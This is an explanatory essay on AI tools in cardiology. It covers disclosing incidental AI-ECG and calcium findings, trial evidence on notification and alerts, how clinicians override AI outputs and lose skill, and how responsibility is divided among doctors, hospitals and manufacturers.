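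A duty to disclose findings doesn't imply a duty to look for them. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) criticizes the view that researchers must search volunteers' brain scans because they have a duty of easy rescue. Nix argues that this duty applies when helping is a small burden for both people and almost certain to do good. Searching scans often burdens researchers, produces false positives and may not help even when the finding is real. AI reduces the work of searching, but the false positives and the uncertain benefit remain. Doctors owe their patients more than researchers owe volunteers, but that doesn't oblige a hospital to run every program it can buy.

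### The right not to know

Patients may also prefer not to hear a prediction. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* reports that a patient panel insisted on a right to know about analyses of their health data, but also saw a case for a right not to know. The study cites arguments that a right not to know respects people's autonomy and spares them distress and stigma when there is no effective cure.

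The study also cites the objection that people can't agree to remain ignorant of a risk unless they first understand that they may have it. A doctor who asks, "Do you want to hear what the computer predicted?" has already revealed that there is a prediction.

Hospitals can avoid much of this problem by asking patients before the test what they want to know. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring*, which discusses AI risk estimates from eye images, recommends that consent distinguish between immediate care, storage and research, and additional risk estimates. It also suggests considering whether to let patients decline uncertain estimates that are outside the purpose of the visit and have no proven benefit. A clinic could offer the same choice before a planned ECG, but an emergency department often couldn't, so the safer default there is to leave unrelated predictions switched off. Not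 calculating a score is the surest way to respect a patient's wish not to know it, because a stored score may appear in the patient portal regardless of that wish.

### Three cases

Suppose a 72-year-old man has an ECG before a hip replacement, and the software flags probable aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 3.1% of Americans aged 65 to 85 have at least a moderate form, so the flag could well be a false alarm. An echocardiogram can show whether he has it, and *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* recommends using AI-ECG to decide who should have this scan first.

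The disease is serious and treatable. In the EARLY-TAVR trial, patients without symptoms who had early treatment did better than those who were only monitored, on a combined measure of death, stroke and unplanned hospital admission for heart problems. The anaesthetist also needs to know about a narrowed valve. Unless the man has refused such information, the surgical team should tell him about the flag and offer the scan. A false alarm would mainly delay his operation and leave him with a painful hip for more weeks, so the hospital needs to be able to do the scan quickly.

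In the second case, a 60-year-old woman has an ECG to check that a new drug is safe for her, and a model reports a high risk of death within five years without identifying a cause. The model may be good at ranking patients by risk, but its percentage could still be wrong for her. Models can estimate age from an ECG, so the doctor should find out whether her risk is high for a 60-year-old or only compared with younger patients.

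Even an accurate score would leave her doctor with little to offer. The Taiwanese mortality alerts seem to have saved lives, but that was among hospital patients over 90 days, and nobody can monitor a patient that closely for five years. If 20 out of 100 people with her score died in that time, the other 80 would have lived with a frightening prediction that didn't come true. Her doctor can check her blood pressure and ask about smoking without any prediction. Until a trial shows that acting on such scores helps outpatients, the hospital has little reason to calculate them, and the doctor shouldn't volunteer one. If she asks, or if the score leads to further tests, the doctor should tell her about it.

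In the third case, another Stockholm physician imagined a 22-year-old whose ECG showed an increased risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease with no cure. The physician asked, "How should they live their life?"

Software that predicts a rare genetic disease from routine ECGs would probably be too inaccurate to use, whether or not the disease could be treated. Suppose one person in 10,000 will develop the disease, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, far better than today's AI-ECG products. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of flags would be right. A genetic test could show whether a flag was right, but to offer it the doctor would have to tell the patient about the suspected disease, and a positive result would also have implications for the patient's parents and siblings. A hospital shouldn't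 run such software on routine ECGs. If the software were far more accurate, the decision to use it would depend mainly on the patient's wishes, because some people would want to know before having children.

### How far the BRCA comparison holds

One of the Stockholm physicians compared AI-ECG with testing for mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Allgårdh and colleagues find the comparison useful because it shows that a risk can matter to a patient even if the disease is far from certain. Both kinds of result can also affect relatives. Shaulian and colleagues note that detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which is often inherited, can lead to the patient's family being screened.

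The comparison with genetic testing is weakest on consent. People usually have a BRCA test because they want to know their risk, and a clinic can arrange counselling around that purpose. A patient who has an ECG for chest pain has not chosen to learn their risk of future disease.

A laboratory can repeat a BRCA test to confirm an inherited mutation, which doesn't go away, but an AI-ECG score depends on the software version and may change with the next recording or update. BRCA carriers also have established options, including closer monitoring and preventive surgery, while a patient with an unexplained mortality score has none. The comparison with BRCA testing therefore works best for a finding like hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which other tests can confirm.

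### What happened when patients and clinicians were told

The best evidence on disclosing incidental AI findings comes from studies of coronary calcium. In NOTIFY-1, a randomized project at Stanford, researchers ran an algorithm on chest CT scans taken from 2014 to 2019. The patients had no known disease caused by plaque in the arteries and had never been prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The algorithm found calcium in 424 of the 2,113 patients who met the initial criteria. After reviewing medical records and excluding more patients, the team randomly assigned 194 to notification or usual care.

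A radiologist also checked the scans and confirmed calcium in 173 of the 194 patients. Without this check, about one in nine notices would have been about calcium that a radiologist couldn't confirm. The radiologist could check the finding because calcium is visible on the scan. Patients in the notification group and their primary care clinicians then received an image of the calcium and the guideline recommendations on statins.

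A later trial, AI INFORM, notified only clinicians, by email and an alert in the health record. *AI INFORM Trial* (Huck, Blair and colleagues, 2026) reports results from one centre.

| | NOTIFY-1 | AI INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 173 | 660 |
| Who received the notice | Patient and clinician | Clinician |
| Treatment measured at six months | Statin prescription | Any cholesterol drug started or increased |
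| Treated, with notice | 51.2% | 42.5% |
| Treated, usual care | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| Further heart tests, with notice | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| Further heart tests, usual care | 2.3% | 16.9% |

Notices changed treatment in both trials. About half of the notified patients in NOTIFY-1 still had no statin after six months. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the notice left the decision to patients and their clinicians.

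NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM had different results on testing. In NOTIFY-1, notifying patients directly may have led more of them to ask for tests, but the trials also differed in other ways. The AI INFORM figures cover only non-invasive imaging, and the hospital in that trial tested far more patients under usual care, so a small effect would have been harder to see.

After a year, LDL ("bad") cholesterol had fallen by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notification group of AI INFORM and 4 mg/dL in the usual-care group. Ron Blankstein, one of the investigators, told Hall (2026), in *SCCT*, that this shows patients were taking the drugs. But nine patients in the notification group had died, compared with two under usual care. The difference is probably due to chance, because the numbers are small and the team compared many outcomes, and only four of the nine deaths were cardiovascular. Still, it was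 statistically significant (P = 0.035), and the poster's conclusions omit it. The maker of the software helped fund the trial. The trial is still running at other centres, whose results should show whether the difference persists.

Nobody has yet shown that these notices prevent heart attacks. The closest evidence comes from CorCal Outcomes, a trial of 5,772 people that used dedicated calcium scans instead of incidental findings. Doctors based statin advice on calcium in one group and on ordinary risk factors in the other. The ESC reports that 2.7% of patients in each group died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery. There were too few events to show that the methods were equally good. Among patients advised to take a statin, 62% in the calcium group kept taking it, compared with 23% in the other group. A larger trial of incidental calcium, with a planned 40,000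 participants, is due to finish in 2032, according to BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)*.

Evidence on anxiety is also indirect. Patel and Williams describe ROBINSCA, a trial that randomly assigned 43,447 people to heart screening with a calcium scan or with traditional risk factors. People who learned they had a high calcium score were slightly more anxious than others, but the difference was too small to matter clinically. They were in a heart-screening trial, though, so the news may have shocked them less than it would someone scanned for a cough.

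### What to settle before switching the software on

One Stockholm physician wanted specialist associations to issue guidelines on such findings, and said, "I don't wish to sit entirely alone as a doctor." Allgårdh and colleagues recommend a protocol that specifies which findings to disclose, who tells the patient, how to communicate uncertainty and what follow-up to offer. The hospital should also decide which outputs to switch on and which of those patients can decline in advance.

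The protocol needs to name who is responsible for each finding, because findings can easily be overlooked when care passes between doctors. *Coronary artery calcification detected on low‐dose computed tomography* reports on people in an Australian lung cancer screening programme that didn't use AI to detect calcium. Although 78% saw their family doctor about the results, only 28% learned that they had coronary calcium. For the man awaiting a hip replacement, the protocol might make the preoperative clinic responsible for telling him and ordering the scan, and his family doctor responsible for any later care.

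When a finding can be checked, someone should confirm it before the patient hears about it. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Heart Disease Faster* (Hodson, 2026) describes software at Stamford Health in Connecticut that measures calcium on chest scans, automatically notifies the ordering physician of high scores and recommends a cardiology referral. This is fast, but a radiologist should still look at the scan first. In a separate study, the software agreed with radiologists on more than 90% of scans, but Blankstein told Hall that someone always has to check that it has marked calcium correctly.

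The protocol must also specify when to stop testing. Patel and Williams summarize UK guidance as recommending a review of risk factors but no further imaging for people who have calcium but no symptoms. In the Australian programme, 17% of participants had more tests because of their calcium and 6% had an invasive angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries through a thin tube), while only 10% had a change in medication.

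Hospitals can estimate the workload in advance. If a hospital records 50,000 ECGs a year and the software flags 6% of them, as it did with patients in the EAGLE trial, staff will have about 58 flags a week to review. The hospital needs enough appointments and echocardiograms for these patients without making those with symptoms wait longer.

The protocol also has to cover old recordings. In NOTIFY-1, record review and other exclusions removed more than half of the 424 patients with AI-detected calcium. A hospital that searches its archive without such a review could send notices to people who already have a diagnosis, or to the families of people who have died.

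## How clinicians override AI and how often they are right to

An override is a clinician's decision to reject, change or not act on an AI output. For example, the doctor of the woman flagged before her operation could decide that she doesn't need an ultrasound. The doctor would probably be right about her heart, since about nine in ten flags like hers are false alarms. But skipping the scan would still be a poor decision, because it is harmless and about one in ten women with flags like hers has a treatable disease.

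### Two kinds of mistake

A clinician who reviews AI outputs can accept a wrong one because of automation bias or reject a correct one out of suspicion, so trying harder to catch the software's mistakes will usually mean rejecting more correct outputs too.

The table shows four imaginary reviewers of the same 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs rejected | Total overrides | Right after review |
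|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides selectively | 70 | 30 | 100 | 940 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 100 | 820 |
| Distrusts the software | 85 | 215 | 300 | 770 |

The last column is 900 plus the wrong outputs corrected minus the right outputs rejected. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. The selective reviewer and the random one both override 10% of outputs, so a hospital couldn't tell from this rate alone which one it employed.

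The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The selective reviewer corrects 70% of wrong outputs and rejects about 3% of right ones. If the software were right 98% of the time, it would make 20 mistakes in 1,000 results. The same reviewer would correct 14 of them but reject about 33 correct results, lowering accuracy from 98% to about 96%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of overrides when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Among 1,000 people like the woman, 20 have a weak heart. The software in the earlier example flags 164 of the 1,000 and is right about 850 overall. A doctor who dismissed every flag would be right about 980 but would find nobody with a weak heart. It makes more sense to compare how many unnecessary tests the overrides avoid with how many weak hearts they miss. Dismissing 100 such flags avoids about 90 unnecessary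 ultrasounds and leaves about 10 weak hearts undetected.

### Four workflow designs

Hospitals can build the clinician's choice into their software in several ways. The designs differ most in what happens if the clinician does nothing.

| Design | Example | How the clinician overrides | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only after signature | A rhythm label that stays out of the record until a cardiologist signs it | Refuses to sign, or replaces the label | Nobody receives the result |
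| Editable draft | An echocardiogram report written by software | Changes a measurement or sentence before signing | Each line left alone goes into the signed report |
| Alert that can be dismissed | A low-ejection-fraction flag in an inbox | Dismisses the alert | The patient gets the usual care |
| Action unless stopped | A referral to a heart-valve team | Declines before the deadline | The referral goes ahead |

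When software holds a result until someone signs it, no patient gets treatment because of a label nobody has read. But inattention delays the result, and an emergency doctor can't wait for a cardiologist who signs a batch of recordings at the end of the day.

The clinician must also sign a draft report, but can override one line and accept the rest. Wrong lines are visible, but if the software has missed fluid around the heart, the draft contains nothing to correct, and the clinician will notice the fluid only by checking the video for it.

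A dismissible AI alert has no effect if the doctor ignores it. Strictly speaking, a doctor who never opened the alert made no decision and so didn't override the AI, but an unread alert and a carefully rejected one can look the same in a hospital's records. Doctors also find alerts easier to ignore as the number of alerts grows. Decera Clinical's report on a discussion among heart specialists describes a warning from Francisco Lopez-Jimenez that running several AI models side by side can add to clinicians' administrative work and lead to alert fatigue.

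In the same discussion, Sammy Elmariah described software that alerts a doctor to possible aortic stenosis based on an echocardiogram. The doctor can accept or decline a referral with one click, but if the doctor ignores the alert for two weeks, the system automatically refers the patient to the valve team. Decera Clinical calls this a human-in-the-loop safety net. That description fits the first two weeks, but the referral then takes effect without anyone having reviewed the alert, which leaves the doctor on the loop at most. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2025) lists automatic opt-out referrals to valve clinics among its possible next steps.

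The design is reasonable for a valve referral. It protects patients if a message is overlooked, and a mistaken referral leads to an unnecessary appointment, which they can decline. The valve specialists can also check the echocardiogram to see whether the valve is narrow. The same design would be dangerous for starting blood thinners after AI labels a tracing as atrial fibrillation, because the patient would be at risk of bleeding before anyone had looked at the tracing.

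### Rhythm labels that doctors failed to correct

The longest record of overrides comes from conventional computer readings of ECGs. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, the physician who had ordered the ECG didn't correct the mistake.

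These errors led to inappropriate treatment for 39 patients, including blood thinners and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and to unnecessary further tests for 90. Forty-three patients ended up with a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. That diagnosis is hard to remove because a normal ECG the following month is consistent with it.

The programs have improved since then, but doctors still miss their mistakes. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, checked 988 computer labels of these two rhythms, recorded in 2016 at primary care clinics in southern Sweden. (Atrial flutter is a related fast rhythm that doctors also treat with blood thinners.) Only 89 labels (9%) were wrong. The researchers found the doctor's own reading for 77 of these, and 36 of those readings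 (47%) repeated the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started blood thinners they didn't need. None had a major bleed, and five later got the right diagnosis.

This is partly because family doctors read ECGs less often than cardiologists do. Some of the wrong labels were also hard to spot, and about half of them arose from extra heartbeats that made a normal rhythm look irregular. In nine cases the family doctor asked a cardiologist, and the mistake was found every time. Lindow and colleagues suggest that skilled readers at the region's anticoagulation service, which sees every patient who starts blood thinners, should recheck the ECG. This is a good place for a second reading because it comes just before a wrong label can do the most harm and involves far fewer ECGs than rereading them all.

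Both studies began with labels that reported an abnormal rhythm and then identified the wrong ones, so they can show how often doctors accepted a wrong label but not how often they rejected a correct one. In an experiment that Lindow and colleagues summarize, Tsai and colleagues measured both by having internal medicine residents read some ECGs with the computer's interpretation and others without it.

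| Computer's interpretation | Residents correct without it | Residents correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

Wrong computer interpretations misled roughly nine in 100 residents, an effect called automation bias, while correct ones helped roughly 15 in 100. If these effects stayed the same, the computer would improve the residents' average even if it were right only 40% of the time.

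But the residents also gave a wrong reading in 32% of cases where the computer had shown them the correct one. If the computer had been right 80% of the time, the residents would have scored about 64% with its help, compared with 54% alone and 80% for the computer by itself. Automation bias gets more attention, but most of the residents' remaining errors would have come from not following a correct computer reading.

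Experienced doctors would presumably reject fewer correct readings, though they can also accept wrong ones. In another experiment that Lindow and colleagues describe, computer interpretations made primary care physicians 25% faster. Two of the ECGs had a wrong rhythm label, and only 24% of the physicians corrected the first and 10% the second.

### Changes to draft echocardiogram reports

Cardiologists who review draft echocardiogram reports seem to override a great deal. Kaiser Permanente's AI ECHO INSIGHT trial tested AI-drafted reports on existing scans. Its registry entry, *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, describes three groups, in which AI, a sonographer or a cardiologist wrote the first draft. A different cardiologist, who didn't know the draft's source, then finalized each report. The planned enrollment was 1,200 patients.

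*AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) covers trial results that the American Heart Association announced in November. Cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts, which met the trial's test for being comparable. According to *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026), the cardiologists couldn't tell the two kinds of draft apart, so bias for or against AI is unlikely to have affected the comparison.

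The 50.6% change rate is less alarming than it sounds because each report covered 15 measurements and gradings, and changing one was enough for the report to count as changed. Changing a leaking valve's grade by a single step counted as substantial. If the reviewers had changed each item independently, a chance of less than 5% per item would have produced the 50.6% rate. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry lists a stricter outcome that counts a valve grading as changed only if it moved by two grades.

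The similar totals also hide differences in how well the AI did each task. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who wasn't involved, told O'Sullivan that the AI did about as well as the sonographers but not as well as the cardiologists. It was better at assessing the heart's pumping function and worse at grading aortic stenosis and estimating pressure on the right side of the heart. Correcting the ejection fraction and correcting the grade of a dangerously narrow valve each count as one changed report, but Tadwalkar points out that underestimating the narrowing could delay a valve replacement the patient needs.

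The change rate can't show whose drafts were more accurate. It includes changes that replaced a correct measurement with a wrong one, and leaves out errors that reviewers accepted, including any in drafts they signed without reading. The reviewers also saw the draft before deciding on their own measurements, and seeing a plausible number tends to pull a reader's estimate towards it.

An independent standard would help. The final reports in the AI group agreed more closely with the patients' original reports, but as Tadwalkar says, nobody knows whether those original reports were correct. The trial's plan also included comparing the final reports with the consensus of several cardiologists. That is a better standard, though cardiologists who have all seen drafts could share the same mistakes.

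How much time AI saves cardiologists depends on the comparison. They took an average of 4.6 minutes (274 seconds) to finalize an AI draft and an estimated 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. In most hospitals, though, a sonographer has already prepared a draft, and cardiologists took 282 seconds to review one of those. At that difference, a cardiologist with 60 reports a day would save eight minutes. AI may save more of the sonographer's time, since its draft replaces the sonographer's.

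### Alerts that nobody acted on

Draft reports leave a record of what the reviewer changed, but with alerts, researchers often know only that no action followed. In EAGLE, the primary care trial of low-ejection-fraction flags, about half the flags led to no scan, even though clinicians got reminder emails until they ordered one or gave a reason for not doing so.

Nobody knows how many of those decisions were right. Some patients who went without a scan probably had an undiagnosed weak heart. Others had probably had a normal scan recently or were too ill with something else to benefit, so their doctors were right not to order one. To find out, a hospital would have to scan a random sample of the patients whose doctors had said no, with the patients' consent.

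A newer trial tested alerts about disease that an echocardiogram had already shown. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) describes 765 clinicians at 35 US hospitals who ordered 2,016 echocardiograms showing significant aortic stenosis or a leaking mitral valve, the valve between the left chambers of the heart. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to receive either no alerts or inbox alerts with recommendations for care. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients*, the alerts came from Tempus's AI platform, which scans echocardiogram results. A doctor who doubted an alert could check the echocardiogram.

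| Within 90 days | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Valve procedure | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Visit to a heart-valve team | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Deaths | 43 (1,137 echocardiograms) | 18 (879 echocardiograms) |

Batchelor, Lindman and Coylewright (2026), in *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease*, summarize the benefit as a win ratio. This method pairs patients from the two groups and gives the win to the one who had a valve procedure sooner or, if that doesn't separate them, the one who saw the valve team sooner. Patients in the alert group won about 127 comparisons for every 100 they lost (95% confidence interval 105 to 154).

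Even with alerts, more than three-quarters of patients hadn't seen a valve team after 90 days. Some of their doctors may have ignored the alert, and others may have rightly judged that a frail patient wouldn't benefit or that the valve could wait. The win ratio counts all these cases as losses because it ranks any procedure above none. The trial is good evidence that alerts change what doctors do, but it can't show which overrides were mistakes.

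There were 3.8 deaths per 100 echocardiograms with alerts and 2.0 without, a difference that has not been adequately explained. The alerts led to roughly 43 extra valve procedures, and the alert group had about 20 more deaths than expected at the other group's rate. Nearly half of the extra procedures would have had to be fatal to account for those deaths, which is far above the risk of a valve procedure. More likely, the groups differed to begin with. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and the alert group had slightly fewer clinicians but ordered considerably more of the echocardiograms. Chance may also have contributed. Still, this evidence does not support describing the alerts as life-saving. The funders, Tempus and the device maker Medtronic, both stand to gain from wider use.

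An earlier trial, with 285 clinicians, was a little more reassuring about deaths. It tested notices about severe aortic stenosis, which Tanguturi, Abou-Karam and Cheng (2025) describe in *Electronic Provider Notification*. *Benefits of Nudging in Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that the notices increased valve replacement. In the notice group, 12% of patients died, compared with 14% under usual care, but this difference could be due to chance. Fewer than half of the usual-care patients had a valve replacement within a year. Severe valve disease often goes untreated even without AI, so a low response to alerts is less surprising.

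### Overriding a result that nobody can check

EchoNext screens ordinary ECGs for structural heart disease. Cardiologists using it had nothing comparable to the echocardiograms that doctors in the valve trials could check. TechTarget reports that cardiologists working alone had an accuracy of 64% on a set of 3,200 ECGs. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) gives 69.2% for cardiologists who saw the AI's results and 77.3% for the model alone. Seeing the results raised the cardiologists' accuracy by only about five percentage points, while matching the model would have raised it by about 13.

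AJMC also gives sensitivity and specificity. These fit the accuracy figures if about 42% of the ECGs came from people with structural disease, so we can work out the errors.

| Out of 1,000 ECGs | EchoNext alone | Cardiologists who saw its results |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 305 | 272 |
| Disease missed | 115 | 148 |
| Correctly cleared | 468 | 420 |
| False alarms | 112 | 160 |
| Right in total | 773 | 692 |

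The cardiologists missed more disease than the AI and also raised more false alarms, so they weren't simply being more or less cautious. If they had accepted every AI result, they would have got 773 of every 1,000 ECGs right. If each AI result is treated as a yes or no, their wrong overrides must have outnumbered their right ones by about 81 per 1,000 ECGs. Overriding about 150 of every 1,000 results at random would have had the same effect. The cardiologists could have overridden many more than that and chosen them with some skill, but more than half of their overrides must have been wrong.

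Clinicians can trust AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. A cardiologist who sees a normal tracing and a positive AI flag may trust the tracing, because cardiologists know how to read tracings. But the model responds to patterns that cardiologists can't reliably find, so a normal-looking tracing is weak evidence against the flag.

ICNS points out that the cardiologists had no medical history and hadn't examined the patients, which limits the comparison with real practice. A doctor in a clinic would know, for example, that a patient had a normal echocardiogram last month or wakes up breathless at night. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* also describes EchoNext as a way to choose patients for a confirming echocardiogram, so in practice cardiologists wouldn't have to diagnose a leaking valve from an ECG.

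The reply is a good argument for keeping the doctor involved, but it doesn't justify a second look at the ECG. A history gives the doctor a better starting estimate of the patient's risk, but it doesn't help them see what the model detected on the tracing. A normal scan from last month is a strong reason to override the model, while a feeling that the patient looks well is a weak one. Nobody has tested whether cardiologists with the full history would outperform the model, or a simple calculation that combined the model's result with the same history.

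For a result that doctors can't check, the hospital should therefore have them record two decisions separately instead of using a single "reject" button for both. The first is whether to decline the follow-up, which doctors should be free to do, for instance because the patient doesn't want it or already has a diagnosis. The second is whether to declare the flag false, which the ECG alone almost never justifies.

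### Making overrides more accurate

Recording the reason for each override is the easiest way to tell those two decisions apart. Clinicians could choose from a short list, such as "recent echocardiogram", "patient declined", "poor recording" and "I disagree with the result". A hospital that found many overrides under "patient declined" might need to explain the results better to patients. If most were under "I disagree with the result", and later scans showed that the flags had been right, it would need to talk to its doctors. The form has to be quick to fill in so that it doesn't discourage clinicians from overriding.

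Reading the recording before seeing the AI output keeps the AI from influencing the reader's opinion, but it takes time. If the AI ECHO INSIGHT estimate is right, a cardiologist who wrote a full report before opening the AI draft would spend 8.5 minutes on it and lose nearly all of the draft's benefit. A hospital could ask for this on a random one in 20 reports, which would also give it independent readings to compare with the software's. The evidence for reading first is mixed, since the readers in Siena who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start did better than those who didn't.

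For a low-ejection-fraction flag, the doctor would do better to write down how likely a weak heart seemed before the flag appeared.

Doctors can also reject a bad recording, even when they can't check the result. Lindow and colleagues show an ECG that the computer labelled as atrial flutter because the patient was moving. The false waves were missing from the lead that compares the two arms, so the movement must have come from the left leg. A doctor who spots that can repeat the ECG without knowing the patient's true rhythm. A noisy tracing is just as good a reason to repeat an AI-ECG, although the doctor can't be sure that the noise affected the score. Software can reject recordings too, as it did with about a quarter of the scans in the PROTEUS analysis.

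Checking quality won't catch everything. Of the 89 wrong labels in the Swedish study, 53 came from recordings without noticeable disturbance.

Hospitals can count overrides automatically, but the count is easy to misread. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that clinicians have stopped checking its results. A sudden rise might mean that a software update has gone wrong or that a new doctor distrusts computers. Comparing doctors with similar patients is more informative. If one dismisses 80% of valve alerts and another 20%, they can't both be judging well. Large differences are likely, since the chance of a valve procedure varies widely between physicians, even between cardiologists, according to the ALERT investigators quoted in Cardiovascular Business.

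The count becomes useful when the hospital also knows how often the software is right. Decera Clinical reports that the panel recommended tracking positive predictive values and false-alert rates locally. These measures cover the flags doctors followed up. To find mistakes that nobody noticed, a hospital also needs to check some of the flags doctors dismissed and some of the outputs they accepted without further testing.

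### Loss of skill

Clinicians can override AI reliably only if they keep the skills to recognize its errors. A clinician who rarely measures a heart chamber by hand may become slower to notice a bad measurement, and a trainee who has always had the computer's answer may never learn to read a difficult heart rhythm.

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from outside cardiology. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% within months of it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could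 explain some of the fall.

The closest situation in cardiology is AI taking over work from sonographers and ECG readers. Endeavor Health, a US hospital group, reports that AI lets its sonographers concentrate on scanning and spend less time on manual measurements. One of its doctors says that a human always reviews everything and makes the final diagnosis. Both statements can be true today, when the reviewers have made thousands of measurements themselves, but they may be harder to reconcile in ten years if reviewers have had less of that practice.

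Skill with ECGs wasn't high to begin with. Lindow and colleagues cite research in which primary care residents read ECGs poorly and didn't improve over time. These doctors have had computer readings on the printout for their whole careers, but blaming the readings alone would be unfair, since family doctors have much else to learn and see few difficult rhythms.

The obvious remedy is to practise without the software. Reading the random one in 20 reports unaided would keep a cardiologist's skill in use and let the hospital see if it was fading. Trainees need to read a much larger share unaided, probably with the AI's answer shown afterwards so they can learn from any disagreement.

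Doctors who rely on software to flag a low ejection fraction could lose the habit of looking for heart failure themselves. They never had the skill of spotting a low ejection fraction on the tracing, so they can't lose that. The software in the earlier example misses three of every 20 weak hearts, and a doctor who relies on the flag may not ask those three patients whether they get out of breath on the stairs.

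## Who is responsible, with and without a clinician's approval

Suppose instead that the woman's heart is weak but the software reports "Low LVEF Not Detected". Her doctor signs the report, and she develops heart failure after the operation. The software in the earlier example would miss about three in every 20 weak hearts. The doctor approved the report but couldn't have spotted the mistake on the tracing.

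### Blame, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Professional accountability is a doctor's duty to explain their conduct to an employer or licensing body, which can restrict the doctor's right to practise. Legal liability mainly concerns who has to compensate the patient.

A person can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. When a patient wins a negligence claim against an NHS hospital in England, the hospital trust normally pays, but the doctor may still have to answer to the General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors. A cardiologist who signs sixty draft reports without looking at the scans deserves blame even if all sixty happen to be right, although no patient could sue because none was harmed.

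An AI mistake doesn't automatically make the doctor liable. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The dispute is usually about the breach, which depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. The woman would have to show that relying on the software was unreasonable, not just that the software was wrong.

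### Whether the signer should answer for the result

There is a simple argument for holding clinicians responsible when they sign off on an AI output. They were free to refuse it, and people are normally responsible for the consequences of what they freely authorize.

Under this rule, the patient knows whom to ask and the clinician has a reason to check the result. The rule also seems fair when the result can be checked. If a cardiologist signs a label of atrial fibrillation and the tracing plainly shows a normal rhythm, the cardiologist deserves much of the blame, because looking at the tracing would have prevented the error.

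People are usually responsible for what they authorize only if they could have known that something was wrong with it, and the woman's doctor could not have found anything in the tracing even after an hour of looking. The doctor should still answer for other decisions. It would be careless to run the software on a patient with a pacemaker, or to treat "not detected" as proof of a healthy heart in someone who gets breathless on the stairs. If the doctor did neither, the signature shows only that the doctor relied on a tool that a reasonable doctor would have relied on.

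### Operators who absorb the blame

This doctor may still become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation and the organizations behind it.

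One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which suggested that the valve was closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel was misleading.

In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) similarly warn that, in medicine, companies may respond to unreliable AI by adding a clinician as the final checkpoint. The clinician then becomes a "liability sink", drawing liability away from others as a heat sink draws heat away from other components. In their UK project, clinicians held mock consultations about diabetes or childbirth with actors as patients and a simulated AI tool. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever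 happened. Their agreement doesn't show what a court would decide, but the expectation of liability could be enough to make clinicians stop using a tool, which is the "off switch" of the title.

Elish's account fits best when the doctor did everything reasonably expected of them and the hospital or manufacturer made the decision that led to the harm. It doesn't excuse every doctor who works with AI. The reactor operators had minutes to act on bad information, while the woman's doctor had time to ask about symptoms and could have ordered an ultrasound if the answers were worrying.

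### What hospitals and manufacturers owe the patient

When the doctor isn't to blame, the hospital or the manufacturer may still be responsible. The hospital bought the software, decided which patients it would run on and set the time for review. If it gives readers one minute per echocardiogram, it should answer for the errors they miss in that time. In the EU, according to Allgårdh and colleagues, healthcare providers that use AI-ECG must also train staff, monitor performance, maintain data quality and report incidents. The manufacturer chose the training data, tested the model and wrote the instructions, so it should answer for known weaknesses that it didn't disclose.

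These responsibilities can overlap. If the manufacturer doesn't properly test an update that makes the software worse, and the hospital doesn't notice the fall in correct flags, a court could divide the compensation between them. The patient shouldn't have to work out each one's exact share before receiving any money.

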